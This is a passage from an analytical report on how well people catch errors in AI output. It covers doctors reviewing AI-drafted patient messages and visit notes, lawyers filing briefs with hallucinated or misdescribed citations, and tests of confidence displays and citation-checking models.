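There is less evidence on skills that people already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, and reported that doctors' unaided performance got worse after they had been using AI. This was an observational study at several centres, and the researchers did not assign doctors to AI at random, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the decline. Trattner also cites what appears to be the month-long MIT study that Conner-Simons reports, and adds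 that talking to the AI helped people while it was available. That study had no comparison group, so some of the decline in people's unaided judgement may have come from boredom or from harder claims later on.

All these studies measured how well people do a task without AI, not how well they review an AI's work. The two skills are most alike when the AI has left something out. A doctor can notice that an AI has missed a growth only by finding it herself, so if she has become worse at finding growths, she will also overlook more of those the AI misses. But a lawyer who has forgotten how to draft a contract can still search a database and find that a cited case does not exist.

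The World Economic Forum article proposes asking whether the human could still do the job without the AI. This is a sensible question for omissions and misapplied rules, but a reviewer who could do the job alone may still miss the AI's errors. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions could all read a mammogram unaided.

### Whether checking can teach

Reviewing is a kind of practice, so it might preserve or even build the knowledge it requires. Trattner turns this idea into a mathematical theory in a preprint from October 2026. His example is the claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. An assistant correctly says that the evidence is insufficient. A learner can copy this verdict without thinking, or she can ask whether the people in the trial were the people the claim is about. Only asking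 that question gives her practice with a rule she can apply to other claims.

According to the theory, each such attempt strengthens her memory of the rule, even if she gets the answer wrong, as long as she then reads a correct explanation. Reading the explanation without first attempting an answer strengthens it much less. The memory fades between attempts, but it lasts longer if the attempts are spread over several weeks than if she makes the same number in one session.

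Whether she makes the attempt depends on how reliable she thinks the assistant is:

perceived reliability = (*k* × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (*k* + verdicts seen)

Here *k* is the number of observed verdicts that would carry as much weight with her as the stated figure. Suppose she hears that the assistant is right 80% of the time and gives this figure the weight of 10 verdicts. After 40 right verdicts in a row, she puts its reliability at (8 + 40) ÷ 50 = 96%, and has much less reason to check. She may therefore learn less from an assistant that never errs than from one that sometimes does. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox.

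He simulated learners who practised on 24 claims and took a test without the assistant 90 days later. The gains in the table are relative to learners who could copy the verdicts of an assistant that was always right.

| Practice | Claims checked | Gain on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant always right, and learners know it | 16% | – |
| Assistant always right, but learners hear that it errs | 40% | 2.4 points |
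| Assistant errs, and learners know it | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Assistant always right, but the task cannot be done by copying | 100% | 5.8 points |

This work had no human participants. As Trattner says, the order of the gains follows from the assumptions. Their size depends on numbers he had to choose. The most important number is how much people learn from an explanation without trying the question first. If they learn nearly as much this way as by trying, the gains almost disappear.

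Other research partly supports the idea. Trattner cites findings that working out an answer teaches more than receiving it, and that failed attempts also teach when a correction follows. In experiments on judging the nutrients in meals, people learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they decided first and then saw a recommendation with its explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. None of this tests his main claim, that a check teaches a person the same amount whether she makes it because the task requires it or because she distrusts the assistant. He estimates that a study would need about 530 people in each group to rule out a difference of more than two points.

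The theory also assumes that every claim is followed by a correct explanation from a source other than the assistant. A trainer can arrange this in a course, but few offices provide it. Trattner explicitly leaves out everyday oversight, where errors go unnoticed, and the loss of skills that people already have, so the theory does not address the worry about the lawyer and her contracts. She may check AI drafts for two years without anyone telling her which clauses she should have caught.

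## Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages and notes

Doctors mostly encounter AI drafts in replies to patient messages and in visit notes. Many American patients write to their doctors through a portal, a website or app linked to the medical record, and the number of messages rose sharply during the pandemic and stayed high. In several large health systems, a language model now drafts a reply, and the clinician either edits it or writes her own (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). For visits, a program called an AI scribe listens to the conversation and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects and signs.

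A doctor editing an AI-drafted reply sees the patient's message and the draft, but she has to open the rest of the record to check a dose or an old test result. Some of what she needs may not be in the record because nobody has asked the patient yet. A doctor signing an AI-drafted visit note can compare it with her memory of the visit, but she may have nothing else to compare it with unless she can replay a recording.

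### Eighteen messages and four errors

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes.

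| Error in the draft | What a doctor needed to notice it |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | An attentive reading |
| Outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | The symptoms, and knowledge of what they can mean |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis dismissed as a stomach bug | The symptoms, and knowledge of what they can mean |

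Diabetic ketoacidosis is a build-up of acid in the blood from a lack of insulin. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, as a stomach bug does, but can kill a child who isn't treated quickly.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Fifteen of them missed the error in the ketoacidosis draft. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average doctor missed two thirds of the errors and only one doctor corrected all four. One of these errors appeared in 22% of the drafts and remained in about 15% of the replies after review.

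Some doctors edited a draft but still left its error in place. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft without any edits. Since 13 to 15 left the error in place, another four to eight must have changed something else in the draft or corrected the error inadequately.

The unedited drafts are harder to interpret, because a doctor would send the same reply whether they had read the draft and agreed with it or had never read it. A log of what each doctor opened and for how long, like the one in the prescribing experiment, would help distinguish these cases.

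Lack of knowledge probably explains few of the misses, at least in the child's case. A primary care doctor knows what ketoacidosis is, and many of the 15 would presumably have thought of it if the message had arrived without a draft. The typo also suggests this. In the emissions experiment, people caught slips far more often than errors they needed a rule to spot, but here at least 13 doctors let through a misspelt medicine. Many of them may have been reading quickly for the gist, or they may have seen the typo and thought the patient would understand.

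After the task, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. These ratings are very weak evidence of safety, because a doctor who missed the errors has no reason to call the drafts unsafe. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. They also mention fatigue and a tendency to stop looking for other diagnoses after reading a plausible one in the draft. The simulation cannot show which mattered most.

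The study was also very small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the differences between the miss rates for the four errors are too uncertain to interpret. Each error appeared in only one draft, and a different typo might have been much easier to see. Every doctor worked with drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the blood clot without one. The doctors might have been more careful with real patients, or less careful with a full inbox.

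In practice, clinicians don't use most drafts. In one live pilot that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed computer logs from a New York health system and found that 75 clinicians used 19.4% of drafts. A wrong draft that nobody uses does little harm, so applying the simulation's miss rate to every draft in a hospital would exaggerate the danger. But clinicians presumably use the drafts that look right to them, and most doctors in the simulation thought the stomach-bug reply looked right.

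### Does wrong advice cause the mistake?

Researchers can test whether an AI's error misleads doctors by choosing at random which doctors see it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial Sánchez describes, which used this method with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. The doctors had 75 minutes for six cases and could ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, the recommendations contained errors in three of the cases.

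Doctors who received wrong AI recommendations in half of their cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received only sound recommendations. They put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the cases with sound advice, so they understate how much worse the doctors did when the advice was wrong. If both groups did equally well with sound advice, and the cases were equally hard, the first group put the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice.

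So most of the doctors did not follow the wrong advice to the end. Some never saw it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who did was probably larger than the overall effect.

The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, but not that it leads to worse diagnoses than no advice. ChatGPT's help may account for part of the 90.5%. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showed 72 doctors errors in three of six cases. It doesn't settle whether wrong advice is worse than none either, because both groups saw the errors and only the accompanying warnings differed.

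In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system that searches and cites medical texts. They judged whether each cited source supported the AI's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

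When doctors and the AI disagreed, what the doctors did depended heavily on the sources. The table covers the decisions where either the doctor or the AI was right, but not both.

| | Doctor thought a source supported the AI | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

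When a source seemed to support a wrong AI answer, doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had opened the evidence and judged it, so they missed the error despite checking. The sample is small, though, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random. Doctors who were already leaning towards the AI's answer may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

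These doctors would have done better by following the AI every time, so the results don't show that they trusted it too much. When they thought a source supported the AI, the AI was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the table, and the doctors ended up right in only 101. Across the whole experiment, the paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), which is more than the doctors managed with its help.

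If the doctors' decisions are treated as a review of the AI's answers, the error rate rose from 12.5% before review to 17.4% after it. The doctors ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong (34%), but overcorrection left them wrong in 67 decisions where the AI was right.

This does not mean that patients would be safer without the doctors. The questions came from public collections that the model may have seen in training, which would inflate its score. A version of the same system scored 62.2% on questions about newly published cases, which were also open-ended and so harder to guess. A hospital that dropped the doctor would also miss the 31 errors she caught. The experiment did not weigh errors by their consequences, and accepting a wrong diagnosis may do more harm than rejecting a right one.

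### What drafts leave out, and what editing costs

The child with ketoacidosis urgently needed a doctor to ask more questions, but the draft was about stomach viruses. A much larger analysis suggests that this weakness is typical. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) started from 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system. They used nearly all of these to train models and tested drafts on about 700 messages, a hundred of them partly synthetic.

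The table compares what clinicians wrote with what three small models wrote when they had no special training or instructions for the task.

| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models replied to patients without asking the questions a clinician would have asked. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's account of the research, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the doctor's reply asked whether she could be pregnant.

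A missing question is especially hard to catch. The advice about diet may agree with everything in the woman's record, so a clinician who checks it against the record will find nothing wrong. The problem would only show up in her answer to a question nobody has asked her. Additional training on what good replies contain brought the models much closer to the clinicians, with questions about symptoms in 29% of the models' replies and about medication in 20%.

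Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much editing the drafts would need. A specially trained model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. It counted the sentences that matched, those the clinician would have to add and those she would have to delete. From these counts come two measures:

precision = matches ÷ (matches + deletions)

recall = matches ÷ (matches + additions)

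One of the best performers, Gemini 2.5 Pro given a description of the elements of a good reply, had a precision of 20% and a recall of 43%. The paper combines the two into a score of 0.26 and interprets this as 26% fewer edits.

That reading seems too generous. Suppose a clinician would have written ten sentences. At these rates, the draft contains 4.3 of them and 17.2 others, so she has to add 5.7 and delete 17.2. That makes about 23 edits, compared with ten sentences to write from scratch. Deleting is quicker than writing, so the draft could still save time, but only if reading and deleting an unwanted sentence took less than a quarter of the time needed to write one. In Dartmouth's account, Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may spend more time than she would on writing it. He guesses that the figure must fall below 30% before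 drafts bring a substantial benefit.

Evidence from live use is mixed on whether drafts save time. One trial in Hu and colleagues' review found that doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. In the New York logs, clinicians who used drafts turned messages around 6.76% faster, but the system also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, which gave staff more to look at.

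Clinicians may not want a sentence in a draft even if it is correct. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24, slightly worse than Gemini's drafts. Clinicians differ widely in what they choose to tell a patient, so most of the edits in this analysis probably concern judgement and taste. An older study in Hu and colleagues' review is more informative about danger, although it used 100 messages from invented patients. Cancer doctors read GPT-4's draft replies and judged that about 7% posed a risk of severe harm or death.

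The analysis does not measure how many errors clinicians would miss, because no clinician edited these drafts and the hospital did not use them for live messages. The calculation assumes that a clinician would delete every sentence she would not have written herself. In the simulation, however, seven to nine of the 20 doctors deleted nothing from a draft that could have harmed someone.

### Notes of a visit

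A doctor reviewing a visit note has an advantage over one reviewing a message, because she took part in the conversation. Some errors are obvious to her. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the scribe at a Dutch-speaking heart clinic turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart medicine nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. The clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the note of a patient who had talked about a history of cancer. That line reads well, so to catch it somebody had to remember that no heart doctor had given that advice.

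Errors that a quick reading misses may be more typical. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six scribes for primary care and found omissions with all six, but no errors in names or numbers. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 AI notes with the clinicians' own notes of the same appointments. On a five-point scale, the AI notes scored higher for organisation (4.67 against 3.89) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With 18 pairs, the gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Still, a reader who judged the notes by their organisation would have had no sign of it.

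Several studies count the errors in AI scribes' drafts before anyone reviews them. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used a scribe that processes video as well as sound, in simulated interviews about patients' medicines. Of 2,160 items, 46 (2%) were wrong when compared with a human's record of the same interviews. In one case, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. A low error rate per item can still leave errors in many notes. If each note contained 50 items, and each item had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 64% of notes would contain at least one error.

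It is hard to measure how many errors remain after a doctor signs an AI-drafted note, because researchers need the recording, the draft and the signed note to identify the errors in the draft and see which ones the doctor removed. Asking the doctors is easier. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and rated 356 of them for omissions, invented content and other errors. They also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians checked a random selection of their own notes and considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submitting it.

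Doctors cannot report the errors they miss. A doctor who has forgotten that the patient mentioned chest pain will not notice that the note omits it, either when she signs the note or when she rates it. An AI scribe therefore appears safer when doctors overlook more of its errors.

Memory is also a weaker source than it seems. *Beyond human ears* lists examinations that never took place among the things AI scribes have put into notes. A doctor who reads the note as the patient leaves should know that she did not listen to his lungs. If she signs 20 notes that evening, she may well assume that she did, since she usually does. (The Romanian clinicians, who said they checked about 70% of their AI text against the source information, did not say how long after the visit they did so.)

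Even a doctor who remembers a visit perfectly can miss an error in the note if it came from an interpreter during the visit. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes, such as leaving something out or replacing one statement with another. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into the note and the other carried 12. Most of these were mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, of which the first scribe carried over eight of ten and the second all ten. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting the doctor's words, the first carried over three and the second two.

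If a patient says she takes her tablets twice a day but the interpreter says once, the doctor hears "once" and finds "once" in the AI-drafted note. Even if the doctor remembers the whole visit and reads every line, the note will look right. Only someone who understood what the patient said, in the room or on a recording, could correct it.

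## Lawyers and consultants signing AI-assisted documents

A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief can check it against published court decisions, whereas a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note may have only her memory to check it against. Each citation in the brief gives the location of a decision. For example, "984 F.2d at 943" refers to page 943 in volume 984 of a series of American federal appeal decisions. Lawyers still file briefs with errors that a database search would reveal in seconds, and with others that only a careful reader would notice.

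### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When their opponents and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings. A search of a complete legal database would have found none of the made-up decisions.

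Looking up each cited case detects almost every invented one, so when an invented case reaches a court, usually nobody looked it up. In the interception formula, the failure is then in *a*, not *d*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes one exception, in which a judge attached an invented opinion to his ruling and, as a result, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, briefly carried its full text.

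Confirming that a cited case exists does not show that it supports the claim it is cited for. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a plaintiff in a defamation case must prove. The case exists, and the citation leads to it, but the opinion does not contain the rule. Looking up the citation would have reassured a reviewer, who could find the error only by reading the opinion and understanding which questions it decided.

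Liu and colleagues divide citation errors into five types, based on real court filings. Each needs a different check.

| Error | Example | Simplest check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974) | Looking it up |
| The name and the number belong to different cases | "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", which is the number of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* | Looking it up and comparing the names |
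| The quotation is not in the case | A sentence about courts' power "to police themselves", attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* | Searching the opinion for the words |
| The page is wrong | Page 511 cited for something on page 514 | Reading the cited page |
| The case does not support the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin* | Reading and understanding the opinion |

Even when the checker has the cited text, the later types are harder to catch. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and asked language models whether the cited text supported the claim. The models received the paragraph and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. The table shows the share of altered citations they flagged, from the worst to the best of 14 model configurations.

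| Alteration | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same opinion | 74–93% | not tested |
| The right case, but the wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

When models missed a wrong page, they tended to accept it because it dealt with the same topic. The models that flagged the most citations were not necessarily the best at telling wrong ones from valid ones. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages but also flagged 34.9% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and flagged 4.1% of the valid citations. Claude's sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, was about twice as high (1.4 against 0.7).

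A wrong page is a milder fault than a misdescribed case, since the case may support the claim a few pages later. Verma does not claim that the alterations resemble the mistakes models make when they draft. Three legal analysts judged a small sample without seeing the labels, and on average they agreed with the labels on 84% to 88% of the citations. Agreement stayed high for wrong pages, which suggests that trained people who read the page can usually see that it does not support the claim. However, 23 citations from each source are too few to give a detection rate.

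### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the richest law firms in the world, missed both kinds of error. The firm had filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan, in a case about the collapse of Prince Global Holdings, a Cambodian conglomerate. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, wrote to the judge to apologise for AI hallucinations in the motion.

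A Sullivan & Cromwell motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, as Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports. The firm sent the court a list of roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. The errors included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that were not in the cited cases, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026). Some were ordinary human mistakes in formatting references.

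The firm had rules for using AI. It required lawyers to complete two training modules on AI and tracked who had done so. Its office manual included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also had a separate process for reviewing citations, whether a person or an AI had written them. Dietderich wrote that the lawyers on this motion had not followed the AI policies, and that the citation review had then missed both the AI's errors and others that seemed to be at least partly manual.

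The invented case suggests that neither the drafters nor the reviewers looked it up. A reviewer who confirmed only that each case existed could still have missed the misdescribed authorities. But the reviewers also missed wrong volume numbers, which even a check of the citations' form should catch. The review therefore seems more likely to have been hurried or partial than thorough but unsuccessful.

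A second review helps less than it seems to if each reviewer counts on the other. Suppose the drafters and the reviewers each fail to look up 10% of the citations. Only 1% go unchecked if the two groups skip citations independently, but if they skip the same ones, perhaps because those look complete, 10% go unchecked and the second review adds nothing. Reviews that only confirm that cases exist will also miss a misdescribed case, however many reviews there are.

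Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026). They could use the same databases as Sullivan & Cromwell, but they had a better reason to check, because finding an error in an opponent's brief helps their own case.

### What the database of court cases can show

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected court decisions of this kind since 2023. A Bloomberg column in Mint put the total at 1,333 in April 2026, up from around 90 a year earlier. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 in the version of his database updated on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, lawyers for 587, and others, such as expert witnesses, for a few.

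A case generally enters the database only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, although Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged and never confirmed. These numbers therefore don't measure how many errors AI makes or how often it makes them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the database must miss many cases: nobody spots the error, the judge does not mention it in a decision, or the decision comes from a state trial court and never appears where Charlotin could easily find it.

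The first two of these filters probably remove far more misdescribed cases than invented ones. An opponent can look up every citation in a brief in an afternoon, but reading every opinion may take days. If she reports that a real case does not support the claim, the other side can reply that she has read it too narrowly, whereas there is little to argue about when a case does not exist. The judge may also call the argument unpersuasive without mentioning AI. A misdescribed case is weaker evidence of AI use than an invented one because lawyers misdescribed cases long before chatbots. Liu and colleagues' checking system found several citation errors in briefs from before the era of language models.

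According to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), the company LawDistrict classified 3,609 documented errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. This is the company's own count, so the percentages need independent confirmation. Even if they are right, they don't establish which kind of error is more common in filings, because nobody knows how likely courts are to record each kind. The database has about two invented cases for every misrepresented one. But if an invented case were four times as likely to be recorded, filings would contain two misrepresented cases for every invented one.

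Misrepresented cases may be recorded mostly when a cruder error, such as a fabricated case, draws attention to the filing. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law. A brief containing only the misrepresentations might never have led to a hearing.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of court cases worldwide with AI-generated errors fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have started to look up their citations, the tools may invent fewer of them, or judges may have tired of writing about the subject. But according to an ABA Journal article reposted by Currier (2026), courts have begun to admonish lawyers who fail to notice fake citations in their *opponents'* filings, which should bring more fake citations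 to light. At best, a fall in recorded cases suggests that invented citations have become less common, and it provides little evidence about other errors.

### Tests of legal research tools

Companies sell AI research tools that search a legal database and write answers from the results. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested three leading products and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, in a study published in a journal in 2025. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. These rates therefore include errors that a lawyer would miss by checking only that the cited sources exist. The worst performer, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules to support a proposition that the Supreme Court has rejected, according to Mint.

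The vendor LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A link to a real case shows only that the case exists, so the promise could hold even if the tool misdescribed every case it linked to. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin has tracked such marketing claims and concluded that most of the main vendors overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

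The Stanford figures describe products from two years ago, and they may have improved or deteriorated since. Newer tests mostly cover general-purpose models. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations that came back. About 25% of the citations from early models were invented or carried the wrong name. The share fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which dates from late 2025. (These are shares of citations, while the Stanford figures are shares of answers, so the two are not comparable.)

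Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations elsewhere, so a lawyer might know it. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure was 105. A reviewer therefore has more cases to look up and is less likely to notice from memory that one is misdescribed or does not exist.

Liu and colleagues did not count misrepresented cases in this experiment, because their definition covered only what a lookup can reveal. In a separate test, they put known errors of all five types into excerpts from briefs and asked models with access to legal databases to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. It found 83.2% of the misrepresentations, but many of those came from a set of 300 statements about cases of which only 42 were correct, so a checker inclined to reject everything would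 also score well. GPT-5's combined score for recall and precision (an F1 of 55.0%) implies that only about 41% of its flags were right, so a lawyer using it would have to read many sound citations to find the bad ones.

### Reports without an opponent, and seniors without signals

Consultants and civil servants write reports that no opposing lawyer has a reason to attack. In May 2025 the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a health report containing invented sources, probably the work of an AI. The White House at first dismissed them as "formatting issues" and then issued a revised version, as Haber recounts in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*. The Washington Post had published experts' findings that the citations looked AI-generated, but few reports get that much attention. Even after replacing an invented source, somebody still has to check whether the claim it supported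 is true.

When no opponent will check a report, the last person to check it is often a senior colleague. At law firms, consultancies and accounting firms, partners sign off work by junior staff. According to the column in Mint, one partner can supervise ten juniors without redoing their work because the juniors, though they know less than she does, mostly know when they are unsure and mark those points for her.

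Suppose each of ten juniors writes a memo that makes 50 points, five of them wrong. Each flags ten points, including four of the wrong ones. The partner spends six minutes on each flagged point, so she examines all 100 in ten hours, and they include 40 of the 50 errors. If the memos come without flags and she picks 100 points at random, they include ten errors on average. To reach 40, she would have to examine 400 points, which takes 40 hours.

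The column has no data on how well juniors' doubts match their errors, and the match is surely worse than in this example when juniors are new to a subject. Its claim that AI is never uncertain is also too strong. Chatbots do hedge, but this helps the partner only if they hedge wrong statements more often than right ones.

A junior lawyer who uses AI can still flag her doubts, but she has fewer chances to develop them. When she researched a point herself, she might search for an hour, find two weak cases and tell the partner that the point had little legal support. If a model gives her a confident paragraph with three citations, she skips that search and does not learn how weak the support is. She could find out by reading the three cases, but that would take much of the time the model saved her. The partner cannot tell from the paragraph whether she read them.

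Firms have reasons not to check AI output too closely. According to the column, they see the hours AI saves immediately, while a missed error may surface years later or never. A partner who stops three bad citations before they reach a client looks slower than a colleague who passed the work on.

Judges also depend on junior staff. In October 2026 an appeals court removed a federal judge in Mississippi from a case after he issued an order drafted with AI. The order cited a decision that did not exist, misidentified the parties, quoted invented legislation and relied on declarations by fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The district court explained that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the draft should never have been issued. The judge could have caught the fictitious witnesses and the wrong parties without knowing any case law,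 by checking the order against the case file.

Sometimes a junior does find errors and report them. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over a brief written with the chatbot Claude, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A law clerk had found invented quotations in the first draft. This gave the lawyer reason to doubt the other quotations, since a draft with several invented ones probably contains more. But the lawyer only asked Claude to fix the errors the clerk had found, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

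## Which tools and procedures raise the rate of detection

The Louisiana lawyer relied on the model to correct its own draft. Designers and employers have tried other remedies, such as warnings, confidence scores, second reviewers and automatic tests. A remedy can make people check more often, show them where to look, give them knowledge they lack, or add another checker.

Which of these helps most depends on the type of error. In the invented batch of drafts, reviewers checked 70% of the rule errors and recognised 30% of the ones they checked, so they stopped 21%. Checking everything would raise this to 30%, while doubling the share they recognise would raise it to 42%. For slips, checking everything would help more, raising the share stopped from 56% to 80%, while even perfect recognition would raise it only to 70%.

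### Warnings and confidence scores

It is easy to warn people that AI makes mistakes, but most of them already know, and Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. A confidence score should be more useful because it can differ from one answer to the next. If low-scoring answers are wrong more often, reviewers can focus on those.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of showing uncertainty on 192 people in the United States who had university degrees but did not have medical jobs. The participants judged eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links in an answer or search the web before accepting or rejecting it.

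One group saw no measure of uncertainty. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each. The last group saw shading on individual words, darker where the model's choice of word was less certain.

People who saw the single percentage or the diagram checked more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Villavicencio and colleagues found no clear difference of this kind among people who saw shaded words or no display.

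| Display | Web searches per 100 right answers | Web searches per 100 wrong answers | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 33.2 | 18.0% | 52.8% |
| One percentage | 21.7 | 33.3 | 23.2% | 43.7% |
| Diagram | 14.8 | 31.6 | 18.4% | 49.4% |
| Shaded words | 35.4 | 37.2 | 11.9% | 41.7% |

The averages suggest that the displays saved people time but did not help them catch more errors. People with the percentage or the diagram searched about as often on wrong answers as people with no display, and less often on right answers. People with the diagram also clicked on far fewer links than people with no display, perhaps because they treated the diagram as a check in itself.

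Final accuracy did not improve. It was 65.7% with no display, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the single percentage, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Shaded words mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. Their sensitivity, calculated with the formula from signal detection theory, was about 1.0, the same as with no display, so only their criterion had shifted. The shading shows how predictable each word was to the model, but a false statement can be made up of very predictable words, and a reader may be reassured when it has little shading.

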